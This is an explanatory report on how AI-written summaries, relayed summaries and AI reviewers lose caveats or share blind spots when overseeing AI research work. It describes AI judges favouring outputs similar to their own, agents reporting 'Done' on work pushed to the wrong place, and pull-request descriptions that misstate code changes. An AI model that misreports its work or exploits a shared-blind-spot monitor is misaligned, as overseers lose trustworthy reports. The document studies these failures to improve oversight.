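A fact's position in a long document can also affect whether it appears in the summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes the best-known example, the "lost in the middle" effect. In tests from 2023, models answered questions more accurately when the relevant passage was near the start or end of a long input than when it was in the middle. These tests measured how well models find facts on request, which is easier to score than how well they choose facts for a summary.

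The measured bias towards the beginning of a source can be quite small in actual summaries. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of product reviews and news with each third of the source. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Only 4% to 8% of summaries favoured the beginning over the middle by a clear margin. However, a summary can closely resemble a passage overall and still omit its one important caveat, which these averages might not show.

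*FABLES* (2024) used the longest sources in this line of work, whole books. It collected readers' comments on AI summaries of the books and found that every model tested left out key information, including events, characters and relationships. The models also gave too much weight to material at the very end, such as the author's biography and the dedications. The omission rates are weak evidence about summaries of technical documents today, because those models are now several generations old and a novel has no results section. The weight given to dedications is still a useful example of a salience error, because they don't matter to the plot.

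*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that summaries became less faithful towards the end, and that the drop was larger in long summaries. The models it reports on in most detail, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, are small, and the effect may be weaker in the models that now run research agents. If it persists, it would most affect the limitations and next steps, which research reports tend to put last.

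### Agents compared with expert reviewers

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can draw a conclusion from the evidence, which is harder than summarizing a paper that already states its conclusions. Its benchmark, SciConBench, has 9,214 questions from Cochrane reviews, in which medical experts gather the studies on a question, grade their quality and write a short conclusion. An agent receives the question, searches the web and writes a one-paragraph answer. Filters remove the Cochrane review and anything published after it so that the agent can't copy the answer.

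A judge model then scores the agent's paragraph fact by fact. Precision works as in the previous section, except that contradicted facts reduce it further. If 25 of 50 facts are supported and 5 are contradicted, precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Recall measures how much of the experts' own conclusions the paragraph covers. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

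OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the best of the eight systems in the main test, had an average F1 of 0.337 on 268 recent reviews. A sample of the Cochrane reviews' own conclusions, which the researchers submitted as answers, scored 0.95, so the scoring method doesn't explain the low scores. Of the newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 and six others scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The newer models were tested on a different set of 185 reviews, so their scores are only roughly comparable with 0.337.

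Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall of the newer models (0.481) but the lowest precision (0.264). In the main test, longer conclusions generally covered more of the experts' points but also contained more claims that the review didn't support.

The precision figures may be too low because the judge was given only each review's abstract and plain-language summary. A fact that it marked as unsupported may be true and may appear in the full review. The missing text is less likely to explain the contradictions. The review contradicted about 6% of the facts from o3-deep-research, and because its conclusions averaged about 30 facts each, 73% of the conclusions contained at least one contradicted fact. Some of these contradictions are also debatable, since two doctors who labelled a sample of facts agreed on 69% of the precision labels.

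The researchers read a small sample of 20 agent logs to see where the agent went wrong. In 18 of them, it made errors in combining the evidence, such as overstating evidence graded as very uncertain in its source, or giving an effect size that appeared in none of the documents it had retrieved. Only 6 had problems with finding or choosing sources, so better search would fix a minority of the failures.

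Jung and colleagues also tested OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, without the filters. It scored 0.522 and conveyed about half of the experts' points, even though the Cochrane reviews were available on the web. OpenEvidence may not have used the reviews, so this result may reflect poor reading as well as poor writing.

### From papers to experiment logs

Experiment logs are probably harder to summarize faithfully than papers. A paper already states its findings and caveats, so a model can stay faithful by keeping close to the wording. A log contains commands, error messages and numbers, with little prose to paraphrase, so the model has to work out the conclusion and how broadly it applies. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites evidence that models' summaries mostly paraphrase, while people's summaries rely more on inference.

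Overgeneralization is the finding most likely to carry over to summaries of AI work. It occurred with abstracts, full articles and reports on many sources, and some models from 2026 still do it often. The rates won't carry over, because they ranged from 19 to 89 in 100 on the same medical abstracts. Unsupported composition should also carry over. An agent that tests three changes separately could easily report that they work together, and its log would contain no evidence against the claim.

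Very short summaries of AI experiments could plausibly also omit the equivalents of study design and statistical significance, which are the number of random seeds, the choice of baseline and the spread between runs. A one-line entry in a weekly digest has about as much room as the 10-word summaries in the test. But the test used older models and no logs.

Position effects are much less certain. Logs are usually chronological, so abandoned approaches and crashed runs would often fall in the middle, where models in the 2023 tests did worst. Tests on reviews, news and novels can't show whether current models overlook them there.

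Providing full documents and instructions to match each claim to its evidence worked for Singha Roy and colleagues, and the same remedy seems worth trying on logs. Length may not be an obstacle, because the cited documents came to roughly 117,000 tokens (word fragments) per report for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5. A possible obstacle is that an agent may not reread its log before writing the report. The search agents opened very few of the pages they cited, although they could have opened them all.

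## Experiments on chains of summaries

In the tests described so far, the model that wrote the summary had the original document or could open it. In layered summarization, only the first model has that access. A *hop* is a step in which a model rewrites the text it received.

Researchers have tested chains of this kind with different tasks:

- *Copying*: the model passes on everything in the message, perhaps in another format.
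- *Transforming*: the model translates, edits or otherwise works on the text, and the content should still be there afterwards.
- *Compressing*: the model shortens the text, so it has to leave something out.

Nearly all the chain experiments tested copying or transforming, so it is easy to misapply their results to a weekly digest of experiment reports, which is compression.

### A simple model of loss and error

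Suppose each hop keeps a share $r$ of the facts it receives. After $n$ hops, the expected share left is

$$F_n = r^n$$

With $r = 0.95$ and five hops, this comes to about 0.77, so a chain of five summaries that each cover 95% of their input would lose almost a quarter of the original facts.

Errors build up in a similar way. If each hop adds $a$ new errors on average, and an existing error survives each later hop with probability $s$, the expected number after $n$ hops is

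$$E_n = a + sE_{n-1} = a\,\frac{1-s^n}{1-s}, \qquad E_0 = 0$$

If each hop adds an average of 0.05 new errors and 95% of existing errors survive each later hop, the final summary after five hops contains about 0.23 errors on average, or roughly one error for every four or five final summaries. If no errors ever disappeared, the average would be 0.25, so losing an occasional error reduces the total only slightly.

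The loss formula assumes that every fact has the same chance of surviving each hop, that this chance doesn't change from one hop to the next, and that no later model restores a lost fact. The error formula assumes that new errors appear at a constant rate and that one error doesn't produce others. Calculating the chance that two caveats both reach the reader also requires assuming that they survive independently.

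These assumptions are unlikely to hold for research summaries. If a headline result has a 99% chance of surviving each layer and a caveat has a 50% chance, then after three layers 97% of the headline results remain but only about 12% of the caveats. These numbers are invented, but the tests in the previous section found that models tend to pick the same facts each time they summarize a text. The losses are therefore probably concentrated on certain kinds of fact, which an average value of $r$ would hide.

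### Copying a message

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026), a July preprint by one independent researcher, reports the most direct test of copying. A program turned twelve invented facts, including the name of the person in charge, a deadline and a ban on some action, into a short brief for handing over a task. A model rewrote the brief, then rewrote its own version without seeing the original, and so on for six hops.

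The instructions at every hop were to reissue the complete brief in one of five formats:

- free prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word
- JSON, a structured text format, with six fixed fields
- lines of the form subject, predicate, object
- a flat list of labelled values

Another model call then answered twelve questions from the last message alone, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

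The strong model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, and all of them with the precision instruction. Asking it to also analyse the brief at each hop made the messages 24% to 53% longer but changed the share of facts kept by less than two percentage points.

A much smaller model (1.5 billion parameters) kept between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. It struggled to convert the prose brief into JSON and kept only 80% after the first hop, but then lost fewer than five points over the next five hops. Prose with the precision instruction began at 96% and lost 14.5 points, and free prose lost 21.8 points. In the formula, $r$ for JSON was 0.80 at the first hop and about 0.99 at each later one, so a single value of $r$ would describe the chain poorly.

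Zeng also tested whether errors persist. After the third hop of the small model's chains, a program replaced the name of the person in charge with a plausible wrong one. Three hops later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. In matching chains without the swap, the true name remained in 86% to 100%.

JSON messages carried the wrong name 97% of the time, even though developers often recommend structured formats to stop messages from drifting. A fixed field for the person in charge makes a model less likely to omit the name, but the field accepts any name. A model can correct an error only if something else in the message conflicts with it, and no other fact in these briefs implied who was in charge.

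Some research reports do contain such a check. In the invented training experiment from earlier, the changes on the five datasets average to a gain of 3 points. If a report listed all five changes but gave the average gain as 5 points, the next model could detect the conflict. It could not do so from a digest that gave only the average.

The wrong name caused no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. But a name is an isolated detail, and Zeng acknowledges that an error in a fact that others depend on could spread. For instance, a model that received the wrong baseline accuracy might use it to calculate the improvement and get that wrong too.

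The strong model was also the grader in these tests, and the briefs were artificial, but a partial repeat with another strong model showed a similar pattern. The results are good evidence that a capable model can pass on a short message almost perfectly when told to keep everything.

### Translating, editing and delegating

Chains that transform text have done much worse. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text was a news story about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. By the tenth round trip through Thai, a bus had received the fine. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

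Translating through French distorted the text less than translating through Thai. In the hardest chain, two models shared the work of translating the text through four other languages and back in each round. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, the original supported only about 5% of the claims in the resulting text. Distortion also built up when the models rephrased text in English, so translation wasn't the only cause.

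Two changes reduced the damage. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter prompts preserved more than a simple request to translate, which agrees with Zeng's comparison of prose with and without a precision instruction.

Peters and Chin-Yee, by contrast, found that asking for accuracy made summaries of abstracts more likely to overgeneralize. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model can follow an instruction to keep everything when it copies or translates, but not when it summarizes, and a general request for accuracy doesn't specify which caveats to keep.

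Mohamed and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion parameters, far weaker than those that now run research agents, and few real reports go through 100 rewrites. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models, including the strongest available in the spring of 2026, on realistic editing work in 52 fields. In one task, a model had to split an organization's accounts into files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original document, so the researchers could measure damage by comparing the final document with the original. Each chain had ten such pairs of edits, or 20 interactions.

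The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, finished with an average score of 75%, which Laban and colleagues describe as a loss of a quarter of the content. The average across all 19 models was about 50%. The researchers describe the errors as few but severe, and nothing in the output drew attention to them. Giving models tools for reading files, writing files and running code didn't help in a basic setup. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with them and 71.5% without.

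The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. This matters for AI research because much of what agents edit there is Python. But the models did worse on ordinary prose and on specialized documents such as earnings statements, and an experiment report is more like those than like Python code.

A model's score after one pair of edits was a poor guide to its score after ten pairs. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after one pair (91.5% and 91.1%), but 48.3% and 64.1% after ten. Compounding the loss from the first pair with the formula overstates the later loss for all 19 models, probably because content that survives the first few edits is easier to preserve. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 96.8% after one pair, which implies 72% after ten, but it scored 81%. Loss in a chain of summaries might slow in the same way, but only because the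 caveats were already gone and the chain was passing on just the main claims.

### The fall from 90.7% to 22.5%

In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. The model got 90.7% right when it worked alone with the full question. When five agents worked in a relay, the final answer was right 22.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

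Zeng describes this as accuracy collapsing over five stages, which suggests a steady decline along one chain. In fact Ao and colleagues compared separate relays of different lengths:

| Setup | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with the full question | 90.7% |
| Relay of two agents | 41.2% |
| Relay of three agents | 43.5% |
| Relay of five agents | 22.5% |

Most of the drop in accuracy appeared with two agents, and a third made no clear difference, so the result doesn't fit a model in which each handoff loses a fixed share. A multiple-choice question is short enough to copy in full, so the drop probably reflects what the agents passed on more than any limit on how well a model can relay text. When three agents passed on probabilities for the possible answers, accuracy was 75.2%.

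### Why the results differ

The studies look contradictory mainly because they set different tasks for models of different strength.

| What each step did | Models | Length of chain | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a brief of twelve facts | One strong model | 6 hops | At least 97% of the facts |
| Copy a brief of twelve facts | One model with 1.5 billion parameters | 6 hops | 61% to 82% of the facts |
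| Edit a document, then undo the edit | Three leading models of spring 2026 | 20 interactions | Average similarity of 75% |
| Translate through four languages and back | Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 50 translations | About 5% of claims supported |

Model strength clearly matters, because scores on the same editing tasks ranged from 10% for GPT-5 Nano to 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But even Gemini damaged documents when it had to rework them. The scores in the last column measure different things and the chains have different lengths, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the task.

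*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises a different objection to telephone-game experiments. It reviews 576 studies that use language models to simulate human groups and repeats five experiments under stricter rules. Many of the reported effects disappeared or reversed, including the decay of messages in a telephone game. The paper criticises telephone-game studies partly because they tell agents merely to paraphrase a message, whereas people absorb, remember and retell it. This is a serious problem for claims about how rumours spread among people, but less serious for claims about AI-written reports, since a model that condenses a report often does just rewrite the text in front of it.

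### Compressing the same record again and again

Summarizing differs from the other tasks because even a perfect model has to leave something out. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) measured the effect of one round of summarizing on financial documents. A model read a document and judged the company on a scale from pessimistic to optimistic. When it reread the original, its judgment changed for 7.0% of the written management reports and 5.7% of the earnings calls. When it read a summary instead, its judgment changed more than twice as often with all four summarizers tested.

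When an agent's history becomes too long for the model to read, the software replaces the older part with a summary. It often does this repeatedly during one long task, each time condensing the previous summary together with newer events. This is called *recursive summarization*. If a training run crashes in the first hour of a twelve-hour session, the note about it may be rewritten many times before the agent starts its final report, while an event from the last hour may not be summarized at all.

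*ConCise* (2026) proposes writing a short note after each step and never rewriting it, so early steps lose detail only once. But the notes keep growing with the number of steps, so a long enough task will run into the same limit.

Two papers offer theory on how fast repeated compression does damage. *MaxIM* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, if each update loses at most a fixed amount of the information needed for a task, the total loss grows at most in proportion to the number of updates. The loss can be zero if the summary has room for everything relevant. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, predict that errors on the final task grow faster than in proportion to the number of summaries. Both claims can be true, because a small loss of information can be enough to turn a right decision into a wrong one.

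Colaco and Lahjouji surveyed methods for shrinking what models and agents remember, and concluded that the repeated compression agents actually perform is "almost never measured". None of the chain experiments above repeatedly summarized an AI research record and counted which caveats survived. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take real experiment logs, list the important facts in each, have models write reports, summarize the reports and then summarize the summaries, and check each layer against the list.

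### Why a dropped caveat stays lost

Suppose $Y$ is some fact about an experiment, such as whether a second run crashed, $M_0$ is the log, and $M_1, M_2, \dots$ are successive summaries, each written only from the one before. A basic result of information theory, the *data processing inequality*, states that

$$I(Y; M_n) \le I(Y; M_{n-1})$$

where $I$ measures how much a text reveals about $Y$. Rewriting a summary can make it clearer, but it can't add information about the log that the previous version didn't contain. Ao and colleagues show that, by one standard measure of prediction error, the total loss along such a chain is the sum of the losses at each stage, and no stage can have a negative loss.

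A later model can still guess at problems with an experiment. If a digest reads "New training method: +3 points", an experienced model might add that the result could rest on a single seed. The warning is sensible, but the model would have just as much reason to add it if the result came from ten seeds, so it doesn't show the reader which experiments have the problem.

The first summarizer also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the reader will ask. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists details that seem unimportant when a model writes the summary but that later questions often depend on, including exact values, units, rejected options and negations. In a research log, these could be the learning rate, an abandoned baseline or a note that a test did not run.

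For the same reason, adding a reviewer at the end of the chain may not help. Ao and colleagues had a model assign resources to service tasks using short reports from other agents, and it got five of eight cases right. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right. The researchers calculated that both had made the best possible decisions from the reports, so a more capable reviewer could not have done better on average. A reviewer that could open the full records got all eight right, reading an average of 2.25 records per case.

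## When the same model family does the work and explains it

A reviewer can open the full log and still overlook a crashed run. A second checker might catch it, but may well belong to the same model *family* as the first, meaning a company's line of related models, such as Claude or GPT. At Anthropic, models from one family write most of the merged code and review it for bugs. Two models have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent, which makes a second check less useful.

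### What a second check is worth

Suppose two checkers each miss a share $p$ of the errors in a set of reports. The probability that both miss a given error is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the checkers are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors.

The formula follows from scoring each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has an average of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. The product of the two scores is 1 when both checkers miss and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that both miss. That average equals the product of the two averages, $p^2$, plus the covariance, $\rho p(1-p)$.

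If there are 100 errors and each checker misses 20%, the first lets 20 through. A second checker whose misses are independent of the first's would catch 16 of those and leave 4. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, the second would catch only 8 and leave 12. Its overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so its benchmark score wouldn't show how many of the first checker's misses it would catch.

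| Share each checker misses | Both miss, ρ = 0 | Both miss, ρ = 0.5 | Both miss, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 72% | 80% |

The bottom row applies to omissions. In the medical-notes experiment by Fox and colleagues, one of the better judges flagged only about 20% of the notes with a missing fact. Two fully independent judges like that would still both miss 64% of the incomplete notes, so a better way of looking for omissions would help more than a more independent second judge.

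Two checkers' misses can also be correlated when the checkers have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to spot than others. A positive correlation therefore doesn't prove that they share a blind spot. Suppose half the errors are so obvious that neither checker ever misses them, and each checker has an independent 40% chance of missing each of the rest. Each misses 20% of all errors, and both miss the same 8%, which gives a correlation of 0.25.

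### Reasons for shared mistakes

Models that learned from the same text can pick up the same mistakes. If a popular tutorial recommends a flawed way of separating training data from test data, one model may follow it and another may approve the result. Companies rarely publish exactly what they train on, so it is hard to say how much of the overlap in models' mistakes comes from shared training text.

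Training methods may also make models more alike. After learning from text, most models are trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. If the raters like tidy, confident reports, a model could learn both to write such reports and to rate them highly. A model judging reports may also give higher ratings to text that resembles its own, regardless of accuracy.

Two checkers can also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading report. If the report leaves out a crashed run, both will miss it, even if they are models from rival companies or one of them is a person.

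### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Their data came from two public leaderboards, one run by the model-hosting site HuggingFace and the other, Helm, by Stanford.

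| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if picked at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, average found | 42.3% | 60% |
| Added if one company built both models | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The last two rows come from a regression that estimates each factor's effect separately. On HuggingFace, models with the same basic architecture also agreed 7.6 points more often. On Helm, agreement depended far more on accuracy than on which company built the models. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two, so models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

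The random baseline makes the overlap look more surprising than it is. Many questions have one tempting wrong answer that even unrelated models would tend to choose. Mistakes in the answer key could have a similar effect, because good models would all give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. This could explain part of why the overlap rises with accuracy. The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it isn't a value for $\rho$.

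The task in Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to judging a report. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared some of these ratings with ratings of their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the human rating correlated at about 0.65. Some of this correlation is probably an artefact, because an odd human rating shifts every model's "error" in the same direction. Coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference in this dataset.

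### Correcting for accuracy with CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept all the questions and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, CAPA, is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, which accounts for the probability each model gives each option, so a near tie doesn't count as a firm choice. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

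Two models might agree on 88% of four-option questions. If each is 90% accurate, independent models would agree on about 81%, so CAPA is 0.36. If each is only 50% accurate, independent models would agree on about 33%, so CAPA is 0.82. The same raw agreement is much stronger evidence of shared mistakes in the second case.

If two equally accurate checkers each give a definite yes or no on a set of known errors, CAPA equals the $\rho$ in the formula for two checkers.

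Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that later training makes models more alike, although they call this analysis preliminary.

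Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly multiple-choice questions. They show that models from different companies make some of the same errors, but they don't give a value of $\rho$ for two current models checking an experiment report.

### Judges that favour similar models

By 2024, researchers had found that language models used as judges tend to favour their own output. Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model as the judge was enough to fix this. They had nine judges mark free-form answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

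The average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84 across all the judges. Much of that is legitimate, since a good model resembles a good judge and also deserves a high score. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. It was 0.45 or lower for the four largest judges and at least 0.60 for the five smaller ones. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher scores.

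Kim and colleagues showed how shared errors alone can produce favouritism. They used a judge model's own answers as the answer key, so a model got credit for a wrong answer whenever the judge made the same mistake. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

A faithfulness checker has an advantage over these judges because it can compare a claim with the source instead of relying on prior assumptions. But the checker may still rely on them where the log is ambiguous, for instance about why a run crashed.

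A check Anthropic ran in 2026 gives some evidence on bias in a more realistic task. The company collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a session in an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time.

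Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't always favor Claude's suggestions. A milder preference for them could still have raised both figures, and the check doesn't show by how much.

The company also uses a Claude judge to decide whether coding sessions succeeded. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as successful if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing correction. A session in which the agent pushes its work to the wrong place and reports "Done" could therefore count as a success if neither the user nor the judge notices.

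### Claude's rating of its own share of the research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, relies on the company's own models to assess how much of its research Claude does. The scale comes from Epoch AI, an outside research group, and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without a person). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

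Anthropic had its own models rate its AI research and development using Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint. The models rated 26% of that work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

Anthropic discloses that its own models did the rating. Business Today reports that the company also acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Here the models' familiarity with Claude's writing may matter less than the accuracy of the records they read. A Slack message is an account of the work, and an agent may have written it. If the message credits Claude with an experiment that a researcher designed, a rater could choose AL4 when AL3 was right. A rater could also choose too low a level, because people don't always mention the help they got from Claude.

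The size of the increase somewhat reduces this worry. The February figure was below 1%, so the raters can't have wrongly classed much more than 1% of other work as Claude-led that month. At the same error rate, false ratings would account for at most about one of August's 26 percentage points. However, the error rate may have risen. By August there was probably far more work near the boundary between AL3 and AL4, where mistakes are most likely, and perhaps more AI-written records.

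The claim that Claude's role grew a lot is fairly credible, but the exact figure of 26% is much less certain. A useful check would be to ask the people who supervised a random sample of the work to rate it without seeing Claude's ratings.

An outsider with enough access could do the same. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to its employees'. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's outside review measured the speed of development, not Claude's share of the work, and Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish.

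An imperfect index is probably better than none. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data is mostly capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much automation happens in practice. They propose also measuring the extent of automation and its effect on oversight.

### A third of the bugs behind past incidents

There is also good reason to think AI review helps. Anthropic analyzed past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and estimated that Claude would have caught about a third of the underlying bugs before release if it had reviewed every code change.

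Those bugs had all got past the people and tests meant to catch them. The estimate therefore measures the value of a second check more directly than an ordinary accuracy score, which includes errors the first check would have caught anyway. Preventing a third of such incidents would be a large benefit for a review that takes little human time.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate with the estimate, and a reviewer that raised dozens of false alarms for each real bug would be much less useful. A retrospective analysis also can't test whether anyone would have acted on the warnings, which is necessary to prevent an incident.

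Anthropic presents the bugs as mistakes its engineers missed, so the result is evidence that Claude can catch human mistakes, but it doesn't show how well Claude catches its own.

Repeating the analysis on newer incidents wouldn't settle that, because the automated reviewer now reads every change before it merges. The bugs that get through are those the reviewer missed or people left in despite a warning, so it would appear to catch hardly any. Anthropic could instead have Claude and another company's model each do a fresh review of the Claude-written code where bugs got through. If the outside model caught many more of the bugs, that would suggest a blind spot specific to Claude.

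### Changing the checker or what it reads

A checker from another family should reduce the overlap somewhat, but the leaderboard results suggest the gain may be small. On Helm, two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points less often than two from the same company. In the tests of technical summaries, models from different companies also tended to include the same facts, so they may overlook the same omissions.

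The outside model may also be a weaker checker. If the two checkers' miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose the first checker misses 20% of errors. A second model from the same family also misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, so 12% of errors get past both. A model from another family misses 30%, but its misses have a correlation of only 0.3 with the first checker's. That pair misses 11.5%, which is only slightly better. If the outside model's misses were independent of the first checker's, it could miss up to 60% of errors and the pair would still do as well as the two related models.

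Changing what the checker reads probably matters more than changing who built the checker. In the experiment by Ao and colleagues, a second reviewer added nothing until it could open the full records. The test covered only eight cases, but the gain is easy to explain because the decisive facts were in the records and not in the reports.

A stricter version would have the second checker list its own findings from the source record alone, before seeing the report. A person or program would then compare that list with the report. In the invented training experiment, the checker could list the crashed run without first reading a paragraph that presented the result as a success.

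Fox and colleagues tested part of this idea by having a model list the facts in a transcript before checking a note. This helped, but the model still missed most omissions. A checker that works from the source record alone can't inherit the report's omissions, but it can still treat the same facts as unimportant as the first model did. For example, both models will leave out crashed runs if they learned to treat them as routine.

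A research team could measure how often two checkers miss the same errors in its own work. It could plant 200 errors in reports, remove important facts from some of them, and run both checkers separately. If each missed 40 errors and both missed the same 22, the joint miss rate would be 11%, and $\rho$ would be $(0.11 - 0.04)/0.16$, or about 0.44. The team could then repeat the test with another company's model, and again with a checker that saw only the logs. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge against answers known to be correct. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so the measured miss rates would probably be too low, but the comparison would still help the team choose its second checker.

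## Commit messages, pull-request descriptions and changelogs written by AI

Readers can check a description of a code change against its diff, but how much they rely on the description alone depends on the kind of text. A reviewer uses a pull-request description to decide what to examine first and how closely. A developer looking for the source of a bug may scan hundreds of commit messages and open only the diffs whose messages seem relevant, so one misleading message can lead her to skip the change that caused the bug. Someone reading a changelog to decide whether to upgrade probably won't open any diffs.

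A *message-code inconsistency* is a mismatch between the description of a code change and the change itself. The problem is older than AI agents. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 commit to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, that was labelled a routine update. The commit added a component with a hidden backdoor for stealing Bitcoin keys, and nobody noticed for months. Ordinary human commit messages are often poor too. Earlier research cited in the paper found that about 44% of messages in five active projects lacked enough detail, and that 14% of messages in a sample of more than 23,000 projects were blank.

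### A study of 23,247 pull requests

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents matched the code. The pull requests came from projects with more than 100 stars in AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. They flagged 406 descriptions (1.7%) as highly inconsistent with the code.

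| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted, if flagged | Accepted, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

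Codex wrote 72% of these pull requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects Codex. The rate also varied by type of work, from 1.0% for tests and documentation to 4.0% for chores (routine maintenance).

### How the score works

The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines three signals:

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

Here $s_s$ measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed, $s_f$ measures whether the change touches the file types the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, and $s_t$ measures whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues gave file types the most weight because that signal is the most concrete, and flagged every description scoring below 0.61.

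If a description mentions new tests but the change contains no test files, it might get 0 for file types and full marks for the rest. It would then score 0.60, just low enough to be flagged. A description that gets 0 only for scope scores 0.70 and passes. A two-line description of an enormous change can therefore pass if its words fit the files and the task. The score also can't detect false statements about what the code does.

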